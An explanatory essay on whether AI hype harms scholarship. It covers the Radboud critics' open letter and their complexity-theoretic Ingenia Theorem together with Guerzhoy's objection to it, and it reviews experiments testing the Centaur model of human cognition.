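# Is AI Hype Damaging Science, Scholarship and Cognitive Science?

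## What the critics say AI hype does to scholarship

AI hype means claims about artificial intelligence (AI) that go beyond the evidence or theory behind them. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, a group of scholars has argued that such claims damage scholarship by inflating research results, displacing expertise and weakening theories of the mind. The group's best-known members are Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, computational cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Advocates of AI in science respond by pointing to what it has produced, including discoveries, mathematical proofs and models that predict human behaviour well.

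People on both sides often treat three questions as one: whether AI systems resemble human minds, whether results obtained with AI are sound, and whether science as a whole benefits. These questions can have different answers. A program may find a correct proof without thinking like a mathematician, and a field may accumulate correct results that fewer and fewer of its members understand.

### Prediction and explanation

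Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. As the linguist Emily Bender (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*, an algorithm extracts patterns from these examples, the training data, and uses them to produce outputs for inputs outside that data. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full breadth of human cognitive ability; van Rooij and colleagues use the term for human-like or human-level cognition. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists, philosophers and neuroscientists.

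Much of the dispute is about the difference between predicting behaviour and explaining it. Someone with a century of harbour records can predict tomorrow's high tide from the pattern alone, but they need an explanation based on the gravity of the moon and the sun to work out what the tides would do if the moon were closer. Similarly, a program fitted to records of human choices may predict the next choice well while working nothing like a person. Guest (2025), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, uses "correlationism" for the belief that a match with human data validates a system, and argues that no number of high test scores amounts to a claim about causes.

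### How the dispute grew

Van Rooij objected within weeks of ChatGPT's release, in a blog post of 29 December 2022 titled "Against automated plagiarism". *Critical AI Literacy for Research Integrity* (van Rooij, 2026) still lists the post as background reading. "Stop feeding the hype and start resisting" followed on 14 January 2023. In *How should Radboud University handle ChatGPT*, an article in the Radboud campus magazine Vox, an interviewee explained that van Rooij and Bender both call the program a parrot because it uses probability to recombine material from elsewhere, regardless of whether the answer is true.

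By the summer of 2025 the protest had become collective. On 27 June Guest, van Rooij, Suarez Estrada and colleagues (2025), in *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, wrote to the executive boards of the Dutch universities. The 31 academics who put their names under the text work in fields as far apart as microbiology, law and literature. They asked the universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies, and made five demands:

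- resist the introduction of AI into the universities' own software;
- ban AI for student assignments, as universities already ban essay mills;
- stop normalising AI hype and the industry's account of its products;
- strengthen academic freedom, so that staff can enforce these principles in their teaching, their research and the computer systems they have to use;
- sustain critical thinking about AI, free from the conflicts of interest that industry funding brings.

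Ten weeks later, on 5 September, Guest, Suarez and colleagues posted a longer case, the eighteen-author position paper *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*. The journal *Digital Culture & Education* published it in May 2026. Besides making a positive argument, the paper rejects several ideas it attributes to the industry, among them that academics must embrace the future, that the present wave of hype is unique, and that all students now either cheat with AI or need it. Itql counters the claim that the hype is unique by quoting earlier enthusiasts and critics. A reader at the University of Virginia remarked in *70 years of AI hype* (2025) that some of these quotations, the oldest of which is seventy years old, could have been written yesterday.

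The worry has also spread beyond Radboud. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, the cosmologist Roberto Trotta (2025) wants to safeguard the advancement of knowledge for humans, which Trotta considers the point of academic work.

### Words that resist scrutiny

Guest and colleagues hold that phrases such as "generative AI" impede scholarly discussion because they are meant to dazzle and to avoid scrutiny. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) includes a case that shows how a vague word can have that effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a 2026 interview that fossil fuel use would rise a lot over the next four or five years, and that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the systems most useful to climate science are mainly predictive models, orders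 of magnitude smaller than those that leading AI companies train. LLMs, which drive the construction of data centres, have little proven use in that work. Because "AI" refers to both kinds of model, the usefulness of the small ones seems to justify the energy that the large ones use.

Bender argues more generally that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 grant proposal, where he and three co-authors needed a name that covered a diverse set of problems and distanced their work from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that calculate the shape of a protein, choose moves in Go, match photographs of faces, transcribe speech or generate text. Engineers built these systems separately for different purposes, but giving them one name suggests a single thing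 that learns as flexibly as a person does. Bender concludes that discussing AI without a working definition risks incoherence.

This is right about the specialised programs on Bender's list, since a protein-folding program cannot translate a letter. It fits LLMs less well. A single LLM now translates, writes code and solves mathematical problems, so the impression of one system with many uses is partly correct. The demand for a working definition is still justified.

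Luccioni and LaCroix argue that if "AI" has no single referent, protesting against AI as one thing treats it as an autonomous agent with tendencies of its own. AI companies present it that way too, and public fear of such an agent supports their claims about how powerful their products are. This criticism only partly applies to the signatories of the open letter. They themselves complain that people misuse the term, and at one point they name their targets as chatbots, LLMs and related products. But they demand a ban on "AI use" in student assignments without defining it.

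### Money and the comparison with tobacco

In Radboud University's press release on the preprint, the researchers recall that the tobacco industry pointed to university research it had subsidised as evidence that its products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry funds much of the academic research on AI, and that this risks distorting knowledge.

The tobacco case shows that such distortion can happen, not that it has happened in AI research, and van Rooij writes only of a risk. One could check whether it has happened by comparing the conclusions of company-funded studies with those of independent studies on the same question. Another weakness of the tobacco comparison is that nobody needs cigarettes to do research, whereas a researcher may have good reason to study a company's AI system.

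### Skills, and who loses them

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool or another person now does the work that exercised it. The open letter states as an established fact that AI use hinders learning and deskills critical thought. Guest's paper on human-centred AI, published in *Behavioral Sciences* in April 2026, gives the theory behind this claim. Guest defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour, and sorts these relationships by their effect on the person. Enhancement is beneficial and may teach new skills, as an abacus does for mental arithmetic. Replacement is neutral and leaves the person's abilities unchanged. Displacement is harmful because it deskills the person and usually hides the labour of other people.

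The same object can fall under different headings. Guest gives the example of a child who can read numerals and the plus sign, and can press a calculator's buttons, but has never learned to add. The calculator lets this child avoid learning, which is why schools keep it from pupils who lack basic numeracy. When the numbers grow too large for the display, the child is stuck, while an adult who knows addition can split the sum or use paper. That adult loses no skill by using the calculator, except perhaps long division. The borders between the headings are still not sharp, since the 2025 preprint classes the adult's calculator as replacement in a table but as likely enhancement in the text.

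Guest's verdict on LLMs no longer depends on the user. Guest classes writing essays with an LLM, making pictures with an image generator and seeking companionship from a chatbot as displacement, "harmful, and deskilling in every case". This seems inconsistent with Guest's method. If a calculator harms a six-year-old and helps an accountant, an LLM might harm a first-year student and help a professor who could have written the same paragraph unaided. Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply on a blog about psychological research, makes the related complaint that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. A companion piece, Replication Index's *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* (2025), distinguishes submitting a paper that AI wrote and nobody checked from using AI to speed up coding or find counterarguments, and then judging the output.

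That distinction answers the charge only if people who intend to check actually do so and remain able to. Guest mainly objects that a user who contributes only a prompt has little chance to learn anything substantial, citing, among other work, a 2024 paper by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI can harm learning*. Evidence about learners is directly relevant to the classroom ban, but much less relevant to scholars who acquired their skills before the tools existed.

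Guest's theoretical definition of AI is broad enough to include abacuses and alarm clocks, so a ban on AI in that sense would remove much more than chatbots from classrooms. The word must therefore have a narrower meaning in the open letter.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that scientists may believe they understand more than they do because AI produces results for them. They called this an illusion of understanding in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in March 2024.

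Messeri and Crockett reviewed what scientists hope to do with AI and found four roles. As an "oracle", AI searches and summarises a literature too large to read, and may suggest hypotheses. As a "surrogate", it generates data that are hard to collect, for instance by answering questionnaires in place of human participants. As a "quant", it analyses datasets too large or complex for a person. As an "arbiter", it judges the merit of papers or predicts whether a finding will replicate. The roles attract scientists because each addresses a shortage of time, money or attention.

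People tend to mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own, and so overrate how well they could explain something. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to produce this illusion of explanatory depth in scientists who rely on its predictions. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they consider only those that suit the tools. Under a third illusion, that of objectivity, researchers believe that AI has no standpoint, or represents all standpoints, although it reflects those of its training data and its makers. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, whole fields may drift toward the same questions and methods, and scientists could produce more research but understand less. Messeri and Crockett compare this narrowing to monoculture in farming.

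Better AI does not obviously remove this danger, because people have less reason to work through an answer themselves as AI becomes more reliable. But Messeri and Crockett based their forecast on findings about human reasoning and did not measure how often scientists who use AI fall into these illusions.

### How much hype is there in universities?

In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, the mathematician David Bachman doubts that academics hear much hype. Bachman grants that people in business face extravagant claims and pressure to become "AI-first", but says that in academic and artistic circles, calls to resist AI hype are now far more common than the hype itself and have become a genre of their own. No administrator at Bachman's college has told the faculty to adopt AI or lose their jobs, yet colleagues explain at length why AI will not replace them.

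Bachman reports an impression from one career and gives no figures. Luccioni and LaCroix offer evidence on the other side. They point to universities that promote AI and write it into the curriculum, as in Ohio State University's AI Fluency Initiative, while disciplining students for AI-assisted coursework. Hype can also reach academics without anyone voicing it. A seminar abstract in Universiteit Leiden's *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026) describes software updates that add chatbots without giving staff and students a say. Bachman's advice to ask who makes a claim, and to whom, is still useful, because critics will persuade few people by answering a claim that nobody in their audience has made.

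In a more radical reply, *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) of the University of Michigan argue that the trouble with hype is the power it confers, whether or not it is accurate. They say hype helps the industry concentrate resources, spread its products quickly and keep decisions about AI out of democratic hands. They conclude that teaching people to see through false claims is the wrong remedy, and recommend organised opposition. This conflicts with a central project of the Radboud group, critical AI literacy, which Guest's web page *Critical AI* describes as the knowledge needed to tell nonsense hype from true claims in theoretical computer science. If the Michigan group is right, their objection would stand even if a company made only accurate claims about its products.

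### What evidence can settle

Several of the critics' claims are factual, and some are bold. In its account of the preprint, Radboud University quotes the researchers as saying that AI is "not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". One sound proof or finding by an AI system would refute that claim as worded. Researchers could test for deskilling by comparing what people can do unaided after months with AI tools and after months without them. They could also test the effect of industry money. Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem, a 2024 result about the difficulty of learning human-like behaviour from data, can be judged by its proof and by how well its assumptions fit real systems.

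Other claims are value judgments that no experiment can settle. The letter's signatories hold that the goal of academic training is to learn to deal with new problems, not to solve problems quickly. Trotta's view that knowledge should be for humans is also a value judgment. Someone who accepts these views can consistently oppose even AI that works very well, while a person who wants above all to cure a disease may not care who understands the cure.

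The call for a ban combines a factual claim with a value judgement. Guest and colleagues compare giving up AI with quitting smoking and banning it in public spaces. *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, by cognitivebleed, quotes this passage before arguing that critical adoption works better than abstinence. The comparison depends on the factual premise that AI products do serious harm and the judgement that this harm justifies restricting everyone. Better data on learning could undermine the premise without changing the judgement.

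### The new Dutch code

The critics have had some influence on the rules. Van Rooij sat on the committee that wrote the renewed 2027 edition of the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which covers universities and universities of applied sciences. *New code of conduct for researchers*, a report in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, says the drafters deliberately kept the provisions on generative AI broad so that they would also fit technologies that do not yet exist. One rule in the 2025 draft limited researchers to technologies "whose functionality is known", which, read strictly, might exclude commercial LLMs whose makers keep their workings secret. Another, quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *New code of conduct for researchers*, forbade technologies that obstruct compliance with the code.

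The new Standard 8 in the 2027 edition requires researchers to ensure that their use of technologies "aligns with the principles and standards set out in this Code" (p. 9, quoted by van Rooij). The sentence makes each researcher responsible for judging whether a given use is compatible with the rest of the code, without mentioning AI or banning any product. Van Rooij argues that this judgement takes critical AI literacy. At the draft stage, the committee urged employers to help their staff with it and to write their own guidelines.

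## Does a theorem rule out learning human-level AI from data?

The Ingenia Theorem is the mathematical part of the critics' case. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) sets out to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like or human-level AI in a realistic amount of time. If the theorem applied to real AI systems, neither better data nor faster computers would get around it.

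### Intractable problems

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Otherwise, it is intractable. For an input of 100 bits, n² is 10,000 steps, whereas 2ⁿ steps would take a computer about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. An intractable problem may still be easy for short inputs and even for many long ones, because intractability only means that no algorithm is fast on every input.

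NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether any timetable satisfies a list of constraints. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

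Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly sample from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people do in them, such as a chess position with the move somebody made. The samples contain no errors or bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The resulting program must fit into K bits of memory. They grant computationalism, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find one that comes close.

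The formal version of this task is called AI-by-Learning. Given K and a way of sampling from D, Dr. Ingenia must find, with probability at least δ(n), a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation that comes up at random under D, described by a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be;
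- A(s) is the behaviour that the algorithm produces in that situation;
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of those that people might display in s;
- |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked blindly from B is human-like;
- δ(n) and ε(n) are "non-negligible", which means that they may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are only two possible behaviours, yes and no, and people always give the same one in a given situation. Blind guessing is then right half the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and δ(n) and ε(n) both equal 1/n², the AI has to be right only 50.0001% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's method has to produce such an AI only once in a million attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these easy terms on purpose. They reason that if even this task is intractable, building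 a good imitation of people from messy real data must be harder still.

### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit k and a way to sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a promise that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size, however slow, beats chance by more than a tiny margin. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, despite the large gap between them.

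Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Assume that a fast learning method M exists.
2. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, set K equal to k, and run M on samples of (x, y).
3. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

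If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of returning something better than chance. When δ(n) is 1/n², about n³ runs make it extremely unlikely that all will fail. If no program of k bits beats chance, nothing M returns can do so either, and a large enough test will show this. The whole procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is impossible on the usual assumptions, so M cannot exist.

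More exactly, the usual assumption is that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm, not even a randomized one. It has to cover randomized algorithms because both Hirahara's proof and the procedure above use randomness. Theorists write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP, and it implies the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either, but few computer scientists would reject the theorem for that reason.

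Hirahara's hard cases are hard because of the limit on program size. In these cases, the perfect program computes a parity, which means it checks whether the number of ones in certain positions of x is odd. As Hirahara notes, finding a rule that fits the samples is easy with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a very short program can compute the rule. Listing which of the n positions count takes only n bits, so an engineer with room for a program slightly longer than that could learn any such rule quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K, the size limit, as memory that Dr. Ingenia can buy more of, and in these cases a little more would make the problem easy. Their broader point, that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can compute, holds without a size limit, but it then depends on cryptographic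 assumptions instead of NP-hardness.

### What van Rooij and colleagues infer

Van Rooij and colleagues use the theorem against the claim that AGI is inevitable and near. They argue that knowing a search will succeed in practice requires a tractable procedure that provably finds its target, and that the theorem shows there is none. In their view, dividing the work does not help. If engineers could tractably model language, reasoning and perception separately and then tractably join the models, they would have a tractable way of modelling the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

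They also infer that present AI systems are decoys, which look like a human mind but do not work or behave like one under close testing. Every real system comes from a procedure that finished in a feasible time, so it cannot have solved the intractable problem. They expect such systems to be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much the systems improve. That claim is weaker than it sounds. 100 bits can describe 2¹⁰⁰ different situations, so a system that errs in one in a million of them is wrong in about 10²⁴.

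Van Rooij and colleagues also argue against makeism, their name for the view that building cognition is possible and is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that cognition can't be explained without building it. Van Rooij and colleagues find an early version in Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive science, who announced in 1957 that machines which think, learn and create already existed. If nobody can build cognition, makeism is false. Computationalism could still be true, because a mind may be a computation even if no engineer can reconstruct it from records of behaviour. Researchers can also still use the mathematics of computation to criticise theories. For example, a theory that implies people routinely solve an intractable problem needs revision, because brains, like computers, have limited time.

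Part of this case against makeism rests on the difference between predicting behaviour and explaining it, and does not need the theorem. Bubble sort and insertion sort use different procedures to put a list in order, but they return the same list. A program that sorts as accurately as people do therefore doesn't show how people sort.

### Any distribution, or the human one?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D changes meaning partway through van Rooij and colleagues' argument. When they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, M has to work on whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and in their appendix it learns "regardless of the distribution". The proof therefore excludes a method that can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample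 efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which the proof does not exclude.

This critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

Guerzhoy demonstrates the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would show that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks have done successfully since 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires averaging an image's brightness and comparing the result to a threshold.

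Language models provide a similar example from human behaviour. Let s be a page of text and b the next word somebody writes. An LLM picks a plausible next word far more often than a random draw from the dictionary would, and AI-by-Learning requires only that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n, and that choosing the next word is a small part of what people do. But they apply the theorem to existing systems, which they say fail to meet even this low standard, and they extend it to language alone.

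If Guerzhoy is right, the mistake resembles one that is easy to make about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but it becomes easy when every clause of the formula has at most two terms, so its NP-hardness does not show that a particular formula is hard. Likewise, showing that human behaviour is hard to learn requires proving something about human behaviour. Guerzhoy also rejects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make the result a lower bound for real engineers. Although their data is worse, they do not have to cope with every possible distribution.

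Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and the photographs that people look at contain objects and surfaces, not random dots. A learner can exploit structure through its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional neural networks, which were the first to do well on ImageNet, apply the same small filters across the whole image. This suits photographs because a cat may appear anywhere in them. No bias suits every problem, but for any particular computable rule there is a learner that does well. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find a good bias for learning human behaviour, but there is no proof that they cannot.

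A defender of the argument could reply that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including some that scramble their input beyond recovery, which would make parts of human behaviour unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the training data include the intermediate steps, and easier still if they include a computer program for the same algorithm. Leaving these records out would make the task hard but also artificial. Any repair would also need a precise definition of "human-like", which is hard to give.

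On Guerzhoy's reading, van Rooij and colleagues proved that some easily computed rules cannot be learned from examples. Computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

A later paper places the theorem among other doubts about language models. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the doubts into five types:

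- no computer can produce human-level language at all;
- a computer could do so in principle, but not in a feasible time;
- a fast enough program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data;
- language models lack the capacity to represent such a program;
- producing language is not a computational process.

The Ingenia Theorem is a claim about learning, as are many informal objections that seem to be about something else. Guerzhoy credits van Rooij and colleagues with stating their version precisely enough for others to find its flaw.

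The same paper raises a puzzle about evolution, which is a physical process and produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is an objection to the view that no feasible process can lead to a human-level mind. It is a weaker objection to the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not work from samples of human behaviour.

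### A parity rule and a hidden key

Two rules that both have short programs show most clearly how much structure matters. Suppose a machine receives 20 bits, counts the ones in certain secret positions and outputs 1 if the count is odd. Each position is either included or not, so there are 2²⁰ possible rules, or about a million. Any wrong rule has a 50% chance of disagreeing with a random, noise-free example, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong rules that remain. A few more than 20 examples are usually enough, and after 30, the probability that any wrong rule still fits them all is below one in a thousand. Gaussian elimination finds the right rule without trying all the candidates, and it remains fast for inputs of thousands of bits.

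Now suppose the machine computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its 128-bit secret key. This program is short too, just a standard procedure and the key. A few hundred bits of output contain enough information to identify the key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Under standard cryptographic assumptions there is no feasible shortcut, so no feasible learner can predict the output for a new input noticeably better than chance. The best available model of such data treats them as noise. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow proves a version of this for pseudorandom generators, a closely related cryptographic tool.

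General results in learning theory follow the same pattern. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that, if cryptographic conjectures hold, no efficient algorithm can learn everything small circuits can compute, while more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

Nobody has proved which of the two rules human behaviour resembles more, and it probably contains some of both. People learn to anticipate one another from limited experience, and LLMs have learned a good deal about how people write, which means that much of what people do must have a structure that a learner can find. But no amount of observation will let a learner guess a stranger's randomly generated password. Experiments that compare models with people are needed to find out how much of human behaviour lies between these extremes.

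### Human-likeness and competence

In AI-by-Learning, a behaviour succeeds if a person might have done the same, whether or not it was a good choice. A chess program that reproduces a beginner's blunders would pass, but one that finds a winning move no human would consider fails in that position. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 therefore do not by themselves refute a claim about matching human behaviour.

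For the same reason, the theorem does not limit how competent a machine can be. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level) cognition" as though one result covered both, and they describe AGI as able to solve arbitrary new problems, but their formal task does not measure how well a system solves problems. Engineers also do not have to rely on samples of human behaviour. A program can play chess against itself or practise mathematics against a proof checker, and learn from the results. Even if someone repaired the theorem to apply to human behaviour, a machine might still solve every problem people can, using different methods.

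## Experiments on AI as a model of the mind and a stand-in for people

Cognitive scientists who use AI as a model of the mind need to know how much a match with human behaviour proves. Van Rooij, Guest and others think that the field too often accepts such matches in place of explanations and that its theories get worse as a result.

### What a match with human data proves

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) puts a common argument into logical form. Researchers find that a neural network's output correlates with people's behaviour or brain scans, and conclude that the network works as people do. This follows only if everything that correlates with human data works as people do, which nobody believes. It is reasonable to expect a model that works as people do to correlate with human data, but inferring the mechanism from the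 correlation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained. The paper's example is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. You can use either clock to predict what the other shows, but you can't learn how the cogs work by studying the microchip.

They also point out that researchers treat successes and failures inconsistently. After someone changes the pixels of a panda photograph in a way no human can see, an image-recognition network may label it a gibbon. If a good match proved that networks are human-like, a failure like this should disprove it, but researchers usually respond by adjusting the network.

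Scientists rarely have proof, though, and a match can still support one mechanism if rival mechanisms predict a different result. For example, removing the battery would stop the digital clock but not the other one. A model of the mind therefore deserves more credit when researchers have tested it in situations where a human mind and a good imitation would behave differently.

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) compare AI models to tide tables, which predict the tides without explaining them. In their view, an LLM that predicts behaviour is a similar table, compressed and with guesses for the missing entries. They warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds or for theories, and against believing that machine learning can automate cognitive science. They add that a laboratory task is not the same as the capacity it is meant to test,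 so a program that reproduces people's scores on a memory test, for example, is not yet a theory of memory.

Their claim that AI systems cannot be minds relies on the Ingenia Theorem, so Guerzhoy's objection applies to it too. The claim about automation relies partly on proofs that generating theories is intractable. But van Rooij and Guest say this limit also applies to human scientists, who can only propose theories, often badly wrong ones, and work out how far they hold. If people make progress that way despite the limit, the limit alone does not show that machines will not. Their point that predicting is not explaining is central to the dispute over an LLM called Centaur.

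### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to predict what people do in any experiment a researcher can describe in words. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text to create the dataset Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. A typical transcript describes a choice between slot machines B and C, then lists each key the participant pressed and the points it won.

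They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM from Meta, by training it further on these transcripts. They left its original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. Training used only the model's predictions of people's choices, not its predictions of the surrounding text.

In each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on three experiments that differed from anything in the training data. One gave a familiar task a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options where the most similar training experiments had two. The last tested logical reasoning, which they had kept out of Psych-101.

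They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made. Lower scores are better. Random guessing between two options scores 0.69, and guessing among three scores 1.10.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
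| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

For new participants, Centaur's score is roughly what it would get by giving each choice people actually made a probability of 64%, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack called it the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject".

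The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit such a model to some of one person's choices and then predict that person's remaining choices. Here the older models had to predict the choices of people they hadn't been fitted to. Centaur did too, but an LLM can pick up a new person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript.

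### Does Centaur use the task?

Those habits may account for much of Centaur's lead. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when given no task description, but on other tasks it did worse than them when given no earlier choices.

For example, suppose somebody presses B 55 times, notices that the other machine now pays better, and then presses F 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 presses after the first. It misses only the switch, the one press that shows the person learning. People do tend to repeat themselves, so a model that relies on this captures something true about them, but it may capture nothing about how they respond to rewards.

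Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. They tried three versions:

- they deleted the instructions and kept the account of what happened on each turn;
- they deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed;
- they replaced the instructions with an order always to output J.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or replaced, and on two of them when it had only the keypresses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

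The order to output J is weak evidence for this. The rest of the input still described a person who had pressed other keys, and a sensible reader would infer that this person was not following the order. Centaur had to predict the person's next press, so ignoring the order was more likely to give the right answer. The version with only keypresses is stronger evidence. On two tasks, Centaur had no information about the situation and still predicted better than models that did, so its lead there cannot show that it captures how people perform the task. But it predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does make some use of the task information.

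Live Science asked the Centaur team about these results for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told the site that four tasks do not refute the broader programme, but that Liu and Ding had "done enough to shift the burden of proof". Their experiment also does not explain Centaur's success with the three unfamiliar experiments. Habits in the choice record might account for some of that success too, but testing this would require repeating the deletions on those experiments.

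### Letting Centaur choose for itself

In all these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and then received the person's actual choice. Namazova and colleagues also ran it on its own, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. A model that only repeats the last choice does badly in this test, because it no longer has a person's choices to copy.

One of their tasks had two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 turns. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than plain Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's own play looked more like the target behaviour, but that target came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people, so this result is little evidence of how human-like either model is.

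Their other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they know they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show the same pattern when it played the task itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, people have to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one. The specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and doing the task.

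Binz and colleagues had already run Centaur on its own in the horizon task, with a more favourable result. It earned 54.12 points on average, against 52.78 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The disagreement may come partly from what each team measured. Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur picked the better machine as the turns ran out. Two players can earn the same total through different choices. The teams still disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do, and a joint reanalysis of the same runs could settle this.

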